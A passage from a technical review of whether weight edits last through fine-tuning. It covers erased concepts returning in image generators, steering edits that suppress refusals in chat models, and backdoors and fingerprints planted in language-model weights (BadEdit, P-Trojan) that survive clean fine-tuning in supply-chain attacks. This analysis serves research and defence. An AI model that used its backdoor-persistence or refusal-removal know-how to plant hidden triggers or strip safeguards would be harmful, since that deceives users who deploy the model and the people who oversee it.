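The comparison is cleaner for FLUX, a newer generator, because the filter blocked nothing. The edit cut the number of unsafe images from 11 to 3 out of 50. After fine-tuning, the edited model produced 7 and the unedited model 9, so the gap shrank from eight images to two. This is the study's best evidence that a safety edit faded, but a different set of 50 prompts could easily change a gap of two images.

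### Erased concepts that return

Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) report much larger effects in *Unstable Unlearning*. They erased concepts from Stable Diffusion with seven methods, then fine-tuned for 1,000 steps on other concepts of the same kind. In one task, they erased 100 celebrities and fine-tuned on 250 images of ten others. In another, they erased cars, ships and birds and fine-tuned on images of subjects such as trout, bees and roses. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased concept when the model was prompted for it.

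| Method | Celebrities: before | Celebrities: after | Objects: before | Objects: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% | 95.0% | 19.2% | 99.0% |
| SDD | 55.6% | 96.5% | 0.0% | 35.5% |
| EraseDiff | 0.0% | 69.3% | 0.2% | 99.5% |
| SHS | 7.5% | 89.3% | 39.9% | 99.9% |
| SalUn | 36.3% | 93.9% | 83.1% | 91.3% |
| MACE | 4.2% | 39.1% | 4.5% | 3.3% |
| UCE | 0.1% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 3.0% |

The first five methods erase by fine-tuning. ESD, for example, trains the model to treat a prompt containing the concept as if the concept weren't there. MACE combines fine-tuning with a closed-form edit, and UCE uses only the closed-form edit. SalUn's result for objects is weak evidence, since the erasure had hardly worked to begin with. In the other results, most concepts erased by fine-tuning came back, while those erased by UCE stayed erased, even though UCE was tested with full-parameter fine-tuning and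 the others only with LoRA. In a smaller test, 20 steps were enough to bring back some celebrities erased with MACE. Erased objects also appeared in images where the prompt hadn't mentioned them, such as a car in response to a prompt for an aeroplane, but in fewer than 1% of prompts.

Suriyakumar and colleagues conjecture that UCE edits survive fine-tuning because they map a name directly to something general, such as "a celebrity". This works for concepts that depend on a particular word, but violence and self-harm can appear in a picture without any such word in the prompt. For these concepts UCE was weak even before fine-tuning, with 64.9% of images unsafe after the edit and 67.0% after fine-tuning. UCE's good results for celebrities therefore don't show that a UCE safety edit will last.

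To explain why concepts return, they analyse a very simple diffusion model that resembles the single edited matrix in the derivation of Uk. One matrix W predicts the noise ε in a noisy image x_t = √α_t x₀ + √(1 − α_t) ε, where x₀ is the clean image and α_t is smaller when there is more noise. Erasure has emptied a set of directions C, so P_C W = 0, where P_C is the projection onto C. They prove that the fine-tuning gradient has a component in C of at least

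‖P_C ∇L‖ ≥ 2√(1 − α_t) · √γ

where γ is the smallest overlap between C and the directions of the fine-tuning gradients. They conclude that any overlap at all brings back some of the concept.

The bound is too weak for that conclusion. Since γ is the smallest overlap, it is zero if the gradients include even one direction orthogonal to C, and the bound then guarantees nothing. In a model this simple, one can calculate the gradient directly, and its component in C is −2√(1 − α_t) P_C whatever images the user trains on. The erased directions fill up again because the model has to remove noise in every direction, whether or not the new images overlap with the old ones. Real generators are not linear, as Suriyakumar and colleagues acknowledge, so overlap may still matter in them.

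### When the new images are of something else entirely

*Safety Alignment Backfires* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested fine-tuning on images that, unlike pictures of other celebrities, had little to do with the erased subject. The researchers used ESD to remove nudity from Stable Diffusion, then fine-tuned the model on up to 848 Pokémon pictures. When both steps used LoRA, the share of unsafe images rose from 3.9% to 20.0%. When both used full-parameter training, it rose from 9.2% to 13.6%. It stayed at about 9% when full-parameter erasure was followed by LoRA fine-tuning. The safety edit could thus weaken even when the training images were unrelated to nudity, and users fine-tuning on such images would have little reason to test for it.

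Because unsafe images increased early in training, before the model had picked up the cartoon style, Kim and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning first moves the weights back towards their state before the safety edit. To test this, they took the update learned from the Pokémon pictures and subtracted it from the original model. Their example images then showed less nudity even when the prompt asked for it, as one would expect if the update contained the reverse of the safety edit. *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models* (2024) offers another reason why erased concepts return: the model can relearn them from related concepts it still has, such as "nudity" from "skin".

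Kim and colleagues propose keeping the safety edit as a separate LoRA module, removing it during fine-tuning and putting it back afterwards. A company that fine-tunes models for its customers could do this, but with an open-weight model it would mean giving users the unsafe version and trusting them to reattach the module. *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) instead restricts the fine-tuning gradients to block the updates most likely to restore the erased concept. In the paper's example, an erased Van Gogh style returns after ordinary fine-tuning on unrelated data but stays erased when the gradients are restricted.

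UCE's resistance to benign fine-tuning does not extend to adversarial fine-tuning. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) erased Van Gogh's style with six methods, then trained it back in with LoRA on Van Gogh-style images. After 100 steps with one image each, the share of generated pictures in which a detector found no Van Gogh style was at most 18.5% for UCE and three other methods. That share fell from 99% to 0% for CeFlune, the paper's own method, and from 92% to 72.5% for AdvUnlearn, which uses adversarial training and held up best. In all these runs, the style returned through the added LoRA weights alone. Some of the recovery may be new learning from the 100 training images, because the experiment had no control model that had never seen a Van Gogh.

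## Behaviours changed along a single direction

Researchers judged most edits to image generators by the pictures alone. Glass and colleagues also examined the weights of their edited language models, and found that a model can return to its old behaviour even when the edited weights barely change after the edit.

### Steering written into the weights

Many features of a language model's output, such as the length of its answers, each correspond roughly to a direction in its activations. Activation steering strengthens or weakens a feature by moving the activations along that direction while the model runs. Embedded steering gets the same effect by changing the weights, so the model needs no extra code to run.

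Brevity is one of the two behaviours that Glass and colleagues edited. They took the average difference between a model's activations on prompts with and without an instruction to answer briefly, and scaled it to length 1 to get a direction d. A matrix W that writes to the residual stream turns its input z into Wz, and dᵀWz is the strength of that output along d. The edit replaces W with

W + a·ddᵀW

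so the output becomes Wz + a(dᵀWz)d. Suppose d = (1, 0), Wz = (0.4, 2) and a = 0.5. The new output is (0.6, 2): the part along d has grown by half and the rest is the same. If the first number had been 0, no value of a would have changed it, so the edit can only strengthen something that the matrix already writes. The opposite edit, W − a·ddᵀW, weakens a behaviour, and at a = 1 it removes the part along d completely. Glass and colleagues used this version to suppress refusals, which are well studied and easy to count.

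Embedded steering makes a rank-one change to each matrix, as ROME does, but it targets no single key. The change acts on every input that makes the matrix write along d, usually in many layers at once. In the derivation of Uk, an edit's survival depended on how much its key overlapped with the training inputs. With embedded steering, training on almost any text will involve inputs on which the edit acts.

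### Five models and two kinds of fine-tuning

Glass and colleagues edited five chat models and then fine-tuned all their weights in one of two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the models learned to reproduce 262,144 answers from OpenOrca, a large collection of instructions and answers. In reinforcement learning, which ran for about 420 steps, the models answered prompts from hh-rlhf, a dataset about helpful and harmless behaviour, and a separate reward model scored their answers.

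The edits initially cut the average length of answers to 300 prompts asking for a brief summary from 107.8 tokens to 60.7, and the refusal rate on 100 harmful requests from 0.90 to 0.06. After supervised fine-tuning, the average length was 68.6 tokens and the refusal rate was 0.61. After reinforcement learning, they were 59.4 tokens and 0.07. The table gives the preservation scores, where 1 means the edit's whole effect remains and 0 means none of it does.

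| Model | Brevity, supervised | Brevity, reinforcement | Refusal suppression, supervised | Refusal suppression, reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.18 | 1.09 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.22 | 1.02 | 0.56 | 1.01 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.29 | 1.13 | 0.15 | 0.98 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | −0.03 | 0.96 | −0.04 | 0.89 |
| Mean | 0.73 | 1.03 | 0.31 | 0.98 |

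The mean of 0.73 for brevity after supervised fine-tuning is not typical of any of the models. The three Llama models kept the whole effect or more, while SOLAR's answers grew from 72 tokens to 128, slightly longer than before the edit. Qwen's low score reflects a change of only about ten tokens.

Qwen and SOLAR also kept the least of the refusal edit. The editing method might explain this, because these two models received a partial edit whose strength varied by layer, while the Llama models had the direction removed completely. However, all five models received the same kind of brevity edit, and Qwen and SOLAR kept the least of that too. This suggests that retention depends partly on the model, although five models from three families are too few to show which properties matter.

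### What the unedited models show

Preservation scores leave out what the same fine-tuning does to an unedited model. Glass and colleagues measured this for two of the four conditions.

The correction is small for refusals under supervised fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the average refusal rate was 94% for the unedited models and 61% for the edited ones. This 33-point gap is 39% of the original 84-point gap, slightly more than the mean score of 0.31 implies.

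The score of 1.03 appears to overstate how well the brevity edit survived reinforcement learning, because the training also shortened the unedited models' answers, to 95.9 tokens on average. The edited models' answers were 47.1 tokens (44%) shorter than the unedited models' before training and 36.5 tokens (38%) shorter after it, so most of the edit's effect survived.

Glass and colleagues report no brevity figures for unedited models after supervised fine-tuning, where they are most needed. The edited Llama-3.1-8B answered in 85 tokens before supervised fine-tuning and 70 after it. If fine-tuning on OpenOrca would also bring the unedited model to about 70 tokens, the edit may no longer have any effect, and a score of 1.18 would not show that. They also omit unedited models' refusal results after reinforcement learning, though the edited models' refusal rate hardly changed at that stage.

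### The weights barely moved back

After fine-tuning, the matrices regained almost none of the strength they had lost along d, which suggests that fine-tuning did not restore refusals by undoing the edit. The vector recovery ratio averaged 0.004 over the 20 combinations of model, edit and training method, and never reached 0.02. Fine-tuning reversed at most 0.79% of any edit. Even in the supervised refusal runs, where an average of 69% of the behavioural effect disappeared, the vector recovery ratio averaged only 0.010.

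Part of the explanation is that fine-tuning hardly moved the weights at all. When an edit has completely removed a direction, the share that fine-tuning reverses is

rev = (‖dᵀU‖ / ‖dᵀW_orig‖) · cos θ

where U is the fine-tuning update and θ is the angle between dᵀU and dᵀW_orig, the pattern that the edit removed. In the supervised refusal runs, the first factor averaged about 0.02. An update aimed perfectly at reversing the edit would therefore have reversed only about 2% of it. Fine-tuning often changes behaviour a great deal with small changes to the weights, so low recovery was likely however the refusals came back.

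The second factor measures direction. Glass and colleagues report an average cosine of 0.071, or an angle of about 86 degrees, so the updates were nearly orthogonal to the removed pattern. This average covers only six runs, the refusal edits to the three Llama models, because the other runs did not remove the direction completely. Two random vectors with several thousand entries typically have a cosine of 0.02 or less, so the updates still leaned slightly towards restoring the removed pattern.

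Across all runs, the fine-tuning update was 2.9 times as large along the edited direction d as along random directions. Fine-tuning therefore changed what the matrices write along d, but mostly in response to different inputs than before.

Across the 20 runs, Glass and colleagues found no significant correlation between the return of the behaviour and the recovery of the weights (r = 0.23, p = 0.32). This is only weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because even 20 independent runs would give a 95% confidence interval from about −0.24 to 0.61, and these runs are not independent, since they share five models. SOLAR's refusal edit under supervised fine-tuning had both the largest reversal in the weights and the greatest return of the behaviour. The small size of the recovery, rather than the correlation, is the better evidence that fine-tuning did not simply undo the edit.

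### What "working around the edit" could mean

Glass and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning works around the edit instead of erasing it. An earlier workshop version, *Does Downstream Fine-Tuning Undo Embedded Activation Steering?*, attributed the loss to "alternate pathways" that fine-tuning develops. In the final paper, they acknowledge that nobody has traced such a pathway. The measurements rule out a substantial linear reversal in the matrices examined, but several other explanations remain possible.

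The model may refuse through other directions, or later layers may have become more sensitive to what remains of the old signal. The change could also be in matrices that Glass and colleagues did not measure, such as the attention query, key and value matrices.

The edited matrices could even have restored much of the signal along d themselves. For example, if the row dᵀW was (1, 0) before the edit, (0, 0) after it and (0.0014, 0.02) after fine-tuning, vector recovery is 0.02 and the reversed share is 0.14%, close to the measured values. For a harmful request that reaches the matrix as z = (0.05, 1), the original matrix gives an output of 0.05 along d and the fine-tuned one gives 0.02. Fine-tuning has then restored 40% of the signal for this input but almost none of the old weight pattern, because the input overlaps only weakly with the old pattern and strongly with the new one.

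Whether real inputs behave like this is an open question. Measuring the activations along d after fine-tuning would help answer it, as would repeating the edit to see whether the refusals disappear again. Glass and colleagues expect the refusals to remain, because the recovered behaviour would no longer depend on d, but they did not test this.

In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) swapped activations between steered and unsteered runs to find which connections carry the effect of steering. About a tenth of the connections reproduced 85% of the effect. Applying a similar method before and after fine-tuning could show whether refusals return through old connections or new ones.

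*Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024) deleted neurons that represented particular concepts in models trained to recognise names, then retrained the models until their performance recovered. The concepts reappeared in other neurons, some of which had already represented similar concepts. A chat model that can already refuse may likewise have other components that could take over refusal after an edit. The analogy is partial because the retraining in that experiment was meant to restore the lost ability, while general instruction tuning contains only a few refusals.

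### How much the opposing examples matter

Glass and colleagues attribute the difference between the two edits to the training data. They estimate that about 0.1% of OpenOrca's answers are refusals, which directly counteract the refusal edit, whereas few examples directly contradict the brevity edit. At that rate, the supervised data contained about 260 refusals, or roughly one for every four training steps.

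Other work makes it plausible that so few examples could have a large effect. *DataRx* (2026) mixed safety examples into mathematics data used to fine-tune three chat models. A small number of examples from one dataset greatly reduced harmful answers, but adding more sometimes made the models less safe. With noisier examples from another dataset, safety got worse as their share grew. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) cites an earlier finding that a little safety data can make a model much less harmful, and used 200 safety examples in a training set of 2,000. These models had no embedded edit, so the results show only that a small amount of safety data can matter and that its share of the mixture poorly predicts its effect.

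Testing the explanation directly would require fine-tuning the same edited model on versions of OpenOrca with different shares of refusals, such as none, 0.1% and 1%. Glass and colleagues did not vary this share, which they name as a limitation. Comparing refusals with brevity is a poor substitute, because one edit weakens a behaviour while the other strengthens one, and the outcomes are measured on different scales. SOLAR's brevity edit also disappeared without many examples that directly opposed it, although OpenOrca's typical answer length may have been enough to undo it.

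Reinforcement learning complicates the explanation further. It also opposed the refusal edit, because the reward model gave harmful answers low scores, yet refusals hardly returned. A likely reason is that a model can only be rewarded for refusing if it refuses. With 256 prompts per step and about 0.1% of them harmful, training would have included roughly 110 harmful prompts. Llama-3.1-8B refused only 1% of the test requests after the edit, so it might have produced one refusal in the whole run. Low scores still make harmful answers less likely, but they don't provide a refusal to learn from. In supervised fine-tuning, the refusals are already written, so the model learns from every one, however unlikely it was to refuse.

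Neither edit added a safety behaviour, which is the case that matters most to a developer who wants to make a model safer. One suppressed a safety behaviour and the other changed style. Chat models have usually been trained extensively to refuse before they are edited, so fine-tuning may only have to reactivate an existing ability. An added safety behaviour has no such earlier training behind it. The return of refusals therefore does not show that added refusals would disappear, and fine-tuning data full of compliant answers would put a different kind of pressure on them.

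### Why reinforcement learning disturbed the edits less

The two training methods used different data and settings. The learning rate was 10⁻⁵ for supervised fine-tuning and 10⁻⁶ for reinforcement learning. The supervised runs also had more than twice as many steps, and their peak learning rate multiplied by the number of steps was about 24 times as large. Glass and colleagues warn against attributing the difference in outcomes to the methods themselves.

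Other research does suggest that reinforcement learning changes fewer weights than supervised fine-tuning. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after each stage of training. Reinforcement learning left 68.5–96% of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left only 6–15% unchanged. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a more careful test of what counts as unchanged and found 36–92% for reinforcement learning and 0.6–18.8% for supervised fine-tuning.

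Much of this sparsity comes from rounding. Models usually run in bfloat16, a number format that rounds away changes smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's size. A weight of 0.02 has to change by about 0.00008 before the stored number changes, but a typical step at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ changes it by about 0.000003. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found that about 99% of weights received a non-zero gradient at each step, yet about 99% of the rounded weights stayed the same. They identify the learning rate as the main factor. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) also attributes the sparsity in a 30-billion-parameter model to the conversion to bfloat16. Zhu and colleagues found that the sparsity largely disappeared when they raised the learning rate, but also that reinforcement learning consistently favours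 certain regions of a matrix. According to *Sparsity Curse* (2026), the share of unchanged weights falls as training goes on, so a run of 420 steps may understate how many weights longer training would change.

A sparse update doesn't guarantee that an edit survives. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the updates were spread across nearly all matrices and had almost full rank. Changing a tenth of the entries in each row can still shift the output for any input. In Glass and colleagues' refusal runs, the update along d was on average only three times as large under supervised fine-tuning as under reinforcement learning, but the behavioural loss was 69% under supervised fine-tuning and 2% under reinforcement learning. The size of the update probably doesn't fully explain this difference.

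A better candidate is how much training changes the model's outputs. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared possible predictors of how much a network forgets when it learns a new task. The best was KL divergence, which measures how much training changes the output probabilities on the new task. In a small image classifier, it explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of weight change explained 34–58%. For language models, KL divergence explained 71%.

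Shenfeld and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning stays close to the starting model because it trains on the model's own answers. To test this, they separated two features of the method, learning from the model's own answers and learning from bad examples, and found that only the first reduced forgetting. If the starting model has been edited, a method that stays close to it should tend to preserve the edit.

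*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) offers a theoretical reason for the difference. In a simple classifier whose possible answers have the same meaning but different styles, supervised training copies the teacher's style as well as its answers, and this drift causes forgetting. Under the paper's assumptions, reinforcement learning avoids the drift. Supervised training on OpenOrca could override a brevity edit in a similar way, by teaching the model the dataset's usual answer length. But the proof assumes the model starts with no preference between styles, so it does not cover a model edited to be brief.

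There is less evidence from inside models. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) identified the attention heads that a 3-billion-parameter model used to answer science questions. After two epochs, reinforcement learning had preserved 72.5% of them and supervised fine-tuning 59.0%. The model trained with reinforcement learning also forgot less even though its outputs had moved further in KL divergence, which does not fit Shenfeld and colleagues' account. However, the comparison covers only one model, and the two methods had different starting points because reinforcement learning began from the supervised version.

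Joshi, Srebro and Malach's *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) is the most direct challenge to the idea that reinforcement learning is inherently gentler than supervised fine-tuning. They reran earlier comparisons in which supervised fine-tuning had caused severe forgetting, this time with lower learning rates and smaller batches. In a tool-use task, these changes lowered the score on the new task by about one percentage point but preserved about nine points more on a set of older abilities. With settings chosen for both learning and retention, supervised fine-tuning was competitive with a method that trains on the model's own answers. None of these models had an embedded edit, but the tenfold difference in learning rate between Glass and colleagues' two methods could still explain much of the difference in survival. A supervised run at 10⁻⁶ would be a simple way to check.

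## Backdoors and ownership marks written into the weights

In the steering experiments, refusals came back after training on data that contained a few hundred refusals. Fine-tuning data seldom contains such examples against a backdoor, because the user who fine-tunes the model doesn't know the trigger.

In a supply-chain attack, an attacker plants a backdoor in the weights of an open-weight model and uploads it as a useful general model. A user then downloads it, fine-tunes it on clean data and deploys it. Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, assume that the attacker acts only before release and can neither influence nor foresee what the user trains on. The backdoor therefore has to survive whatever fine-tuning the user chooses. It also has to stay inactive on ordinary inputs, so that the user has no reason to look for it. Persistence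 matters only when users train the model further, because those who run it as downloaded get the backdoor intact.

### From poisoned training to edited keys

The early attacks planted backdoors by training. Kurita, Michel and Neubig showed in 2020 that a backdoor in a pre-trained language model can still affect a task after the user fine-tunes the model for it, as Wang, Lu and Li (2026) recount in *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*

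A year later, Li, Song and colleagues tried to make a backdoor last longer. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2025) reports that they poisoned lower layers because fine-tuning mainly changes the top ones. This helps only as long as the lower layers stay unchanged, and full-parameter fine-tuning can change every layer. The lower layers' output also passes through the upper layers, which do change.

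Other researchers put the backdoor into the embedding of a rare word, the vector that represents the word at the model's input. Zhou and colleagues describe poisoned embeddings that persisted even when many users trained copies of a model and merged the results. The overlap argument from the derivation of Uk is exact here. The embedding table is a matrix whose input is 1 for the current word and 0 for every other word, so the inputs for two different words never overlap. If the rare word is absent from the training data, plain gradient descent doesn't change its vector, unless the model also uses the table to produce its output. In that case, every training step changes the whole table slightly.

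*BadEdit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) inserts a backdoor with the kind of weight edit used to change facts. The key is the activation at the trigger, and the value is an output that leads the model to the attacker's answer. One averaged key is enough to edit a fact about Windows Mobile, but a trigger has to work in any text, and its key varies between inputs because attention mixes the surrounding words into its activation. BadEdit therefore fits several keys and values together, with an update of the same form as MEMIT's. It also fits keys and values from clean examples of the task to keep the model's ordinary answers unchanged.

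### How BadEdit fared in clean fine-tuning

Li and colleagues planted backdoors for two classification tasks, labelling sentences from film reviews as positive or negative (SST-2) and sorting news articles into four topics (AGNews). They then fine-tuned each model on the full clean training set for the same task (67,349 examples for SST-2). Such fine-tuning is commonly used to remove suspected backdoors, so the experiment also tests it as a cleaning method.

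The table gives attack success rates before and after clean fine-tuning. BadNet trains the whole model on examples with the trigger and a wrong label. Layerwise poisoning is the 2021 method. Logit anchoring trains on similar examples but keeps the model's outputs close to those of a clean model.

| Method | GPT-2 XL, SST-2 | GPT-2 XL, AGNews | GPT-J, SST-2 | GPT-J, AGNews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 0% → 0% | 0.08% → 0.01% | 0% → 0.13% | 0% → 0% |
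| BadNet | 73.65% → 22.17% | 30.77% → 3.49% | 95.02% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Layerwise poisoning | 91.21% → 4.78% | 5.15% → 0% | 67.88% → 1.26% | 9.92% → 4.68% |
| Logit anchoring | 54.68% → 29.26% | 84.84% → 34.71% | 90.13% → 43.71% | 86.88% → 17.96% |
| BadEdit | 100% → 100% | 99.95% → 99.91% | 100% → 89.34% | 100% → 85.13% |

After fine-tuning, the success rate of BadEdit's backdoors barely fell in GPT-2 XL and fell by 11–15 percentage points in GPT-J. Models without a backdoor scored close to zero, so practically all of the remaining success comes from the edit.

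The contrast with the other methods is harder to interpret. They had only 15 examples to learn from, which suits BadEdit and handicaps methods that rely on training. In three of the twelve comparisons, the rival backdoor worked less than 10% of the time before clean fine-tuning, so there was little to remove. With the full training set, the rival backdoors worked at least 98.7% of the time before clean fine-tuning, but Li and colleagues don't report how often they worked afterwards.

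Training on 15 examples also damaged the models. With a few solved examples in the prompt, the original GPT-J classified 92.66% of SST-2 sentences correctly, but the version with BadNet's backdoor classified only 49.08% correctly. A damaged model makes more errors on clean data, so fine-tuning on that data makes larger updates to its weights. This may be why some of the rival backdoors disappeared.

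Li and colleagues also trained the models on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers. A backdoor that made the models give one fixed wrong answer to questions about a person's mother tongue still worked more than 99.8% of the time in both models. The success rate of another backdoor, which made them speak negatively about any topic, fell from 96–97% to 82–84%. Thousands of clean examples of the attacked task had left a different backdoor untouched in GPT-2 XL, so how closely the training data matches the attacked task evidently does not determine on its own whether a backdoor weakens.

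### Why a rarely used key might last

Li and colleagues say they chose triggers that rarely occur in normal text so that the backdoor stays inactive in ordinary use and survives clean fine-tuning.

The overlap account, in which a training input disturbs a key only to the extent that the two overlap, supports the second reason. Clean data never contains the trigger, so its inputs never produce the trigger's key and may overlap little with it. An edited fact's key comes from a name made of ordinary words, so names in the training text are more likely to produce activations that overlap with it. Many small shifts from these overlaps can flip a fact while a backdoor in the same matrix barely changes.

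A backdoor can also last for another reason. Suppose that a clean example with input x and error signal e_c changes the edited matrix by e_c xᵀ, and that training on the backdoor itself, with key k and error signal e_b, would change it by e_b kᵀ. Whether the clean step helps or harms the backdoor depends on how well the two changes agree:

⟨e_c xᵀ, e_b kᵀ⟩ = (e_c · e_b)(x · k)

When x · k is positive, the step weakens the backdoor if the error signals e_c and e_b oppose each other (e_c · e_b < 0) and strengthens it if they agree (e_c · e_b > 0). A backdoor can therefore survive because clean inputs have no overlap with its key k, or because clean training happens to strengthen it.

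A rare key protects only the edited layer. The signal that the edit produces at the trigger must still pass through later attention layers to reach the position where the model gives its answer, and fine-tuning on clean reviews changes those layers. So the overlap account allows for some loss even when the trigger never appears in the fine-tuning data. The results for GPT-J fit this, although success rates don't indicate in which layers the loss arose.

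### Repeated fine-tuning

Cui and colleagues tested backdoors under harder conditions on the newer Qwen2.5 and LLaMA3 models. In their test, the user fine-tunes the model first on clean data from the task the attacker targeted, then on tasks from other fields. After several rounds, the existing backdoor methods they tested had lost 50–70% of their effectiveness.

Cui and colleagues' method, P-Trojan, kept over 99%, and its success rate after fine-tuning was two to four times that of methods such as BadNet and BadEdit. If P-Trojan stayed near 100%, the others must have fallen to roughly 25–50%, far below the 85–100% that Li and colleagues measured for BadEdit. Both results may be right, because the models were different and the fine-tuning went on for longer. In each paper, though, the low figures belong to a competing method, which researchers have less reason to tune carefully.

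A rare trigger evidently isn't enough to protect a backdoor from fine-tuning. Zhou and colleagues note that BadNet typically uses rare tokens too, yet in Cui and colleagues' test its success rate fell from 100% to 70% after clean training on SST-2 alone. A word's absence from the training data therefore doesn't by itself protect what the model has learned about it. The result doesn't refute the rare-key explanation for a local edit, because BadNet spreads its changes over the whole model.

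Cui and colleagues attribute a backdoor's survival to agreement between its gradient and the clean task's, meaning that training on either would move the model in similar directions. P-Trojan chooses its trigger to increase this agreement. The cosine between the two gradients was 0.60 for P-Trojan and 0.20 for BadNet, which they take as a sign that clean training conflicts with BadNet's backdoor. But gradients conflict only when their cosine is negative. At 0.20, a small step that improves the clean task should also slightly improve the backdoor. The measurement covers only the final layer's activations, averaged over examples, and may miss conflicts in other layers or later in training. The comparison also includes only two triggers, so it is weak evidence for the explanation.

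They also derive a bound on how much a backdoor can fade. Let L_b be the loss on triggered inputs, which is low when the backdoor works, and let fine-tuning change the weights θ by δ, a change of size at most Δ. If φ is the angle between the two gradients, then

L_b(θ + δ) ≤ L_b(θ) + (β/2)Δ² − υΔG cos φ

where β, υ and G are positive constants. The bound rules out any weakening of the backdoor only when

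Δ < 2υG cos φ / β

Raising the cosine from 0.2 to 0.6 triples the maximum update size for which this holds. For larger updates, the Δ² term dominates and the backdoor may fade. The formula's constants are unknown for real models, so users can't calculate from it how much training would be enough.

The bound also assumes that the model gets no worse at the clean version of the attacked task. Cui and colleagues find that methods designed to prevent forgetting, such as mixing old data into the training or freezing some of the weights, make backdoors last longer as long as the model stays good at that task. A user who applies these methods to preserve a skill may therefore also preserve the backdoor attached to it.

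The papers that present the newest attacks don't measure whether the backdoors survive fine-tuning. In *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors*, Yin, Han and colleagues (2026) wrote a steering direction into the weights that takes effect only with the trigger, and tested it against input filters and safety reminders in the prompt. In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had a language model write the edits by itself, and they call the backdoors persistent because they remain in the weights after saving and reloading. In *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, five language models edited other networks. Some of these networks had already been through clean fine-tuning, but none went through it after the edit.

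These papers also help show whether results for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J still matter. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that weight-editing attacks which succeed on earlier models are less effective on modern open ones. This finding is about whether the edit works at all, not whether it lasts. Liu and colleagues nevertheless reached an average attack success rate of 99.2% on three small recent models, for less than two dollars per run, so it is possible to plant an edit in a recent model. None of these papers tests how long such an edit would last.

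### Ownership fingerprints

A developer who releases a model's weights may want to recognise copies later, for example when a company fine-tunes the model in breach of its licence and offers it as its own. Before release, the developer can plant a fingerprint, a secret trigger that makes the model give a reply no other model would give. The developer can then test a suspicious service by sending the trigger through the ordinary interface and checking the reply. A fingerprint is a backdoor with a harmless output. Because the owner knows the trigger, they can easily measure whether the fingerprint survives fine-tuning.

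In *FPEdit*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) write fingerprints into a few MLP matrices using a version of the AlphaEdit method. Each fingerprint pairs a short phrase with an unlikely answer, such as "MODEL OWNER" with "MICROSOFT". They tested ten pairs in four models of six to eight billion parameters. They then fine-tuned the fingerprinted models for three epochs on one of three instruction datasets, each with 15,000 to 52,000 examples.

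Between 94% and 100% of the fingerprints survived under both full-parameter fine-tuning and LoRA. With ten pairs, a single model can only score a multiple of 10%, so 94% must be an average over several runs. Wang and colleagues also cite earlier findings that fingerprints of this type do not last well when developers insert them by ordinary fine-tuning, and they attribute this to later training overwriting changes spread over the whole model.

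These results bear on the rare-key explanation because they show that an edit can survive fine-tuning without an odd-looking trigger. The triggers consist of ordinary words, and Wang and colleagues found that they had about the same perplexity as normal user requests. Perplexity is higher when the model predicts a text less well, and garbled triggers scored much higher.

Ordinary words can still produce an unusual key. Most fact editors average the key over many different prefixes, as ROME does with 50 random ones. FPEdit computes it for the phrase alone, and the owner later sends exactly that phrase with nothing before it. A bare phrase in capital letters is an unusual prompt in a dataset of instructions, whatever its perplexity. The experiment therefore counts against the idea that the word has to be rare, but leaves open whether the key has to be. Measuring the overlap between the fingerprint's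 key and the inputs from the fine-tuning data would test this directly.

The editing method may contribute as well. Let Δ now stand for the edit, and split the fingerprint's key into a part k_s that lies in the directions ordinary text uses and a remainder k_r. AlphaEdit keeps its edits out of the directions ordinary text uses, so Δk_s = 0 and the edit acts only through the remainder:

Δk = Δk_r

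If the fine-tuning inputs also stay within the ordinary directions, their update U satisfies Uk_r = 0, and the shift in the output is

Uk = Uk_s

Training then can't cancel the edit in the directions where it acts, and can only add a shift through the part of the trigger's key that overlaps with ordinary text. In practice the separation is approximate, because the editor estimates the ordinary directions from a sample of text and because keys move when fine-tuning changes the layers below.

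The requirement for a fingerprint is also easier to satisfy than the one for an edited fact, because a fingerprint only has to work for one exact wording. Wang and colleagues don't want it to respond to paraphrases, since that would raise the risk of a false match. A corrected fact is of little use unless it holds however the question is phrased. Retention rates for fingerprints are therefore a poor guide to how long factual corrections last, but a reasonable guide to how long backdoors with a fixed trigger last.

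### Fine-tuning as a way to clean a model

A fingerprint that survives three epochs of full-parameter fine-tuning is a success for the developer, but it also means that users who fine-tune a tampered model for a normal amount of time may not remove its backdoor.

Clean fine-tuning removes some backdoors. It cut the attack success rate of BadNet's backdoor from 95% to zero in GPT-J and that of layerwise poisoning's from 91% to 5% in GPT-2 XL, though both backdoors had been trained on only 15 examples. It only weakened others, including BadNet's backdoor in Cui and colleagues' test, which fell to 70%. BadEdit's backdoors in GPT-2 XL, the fingerprints and P-Trojan survived with little or no loss. Survival depends heavily on how the attacker made the backdoor, which the user has no way of knowing.

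Several choices probably improve the odds, although no experiment here isolates their effects:

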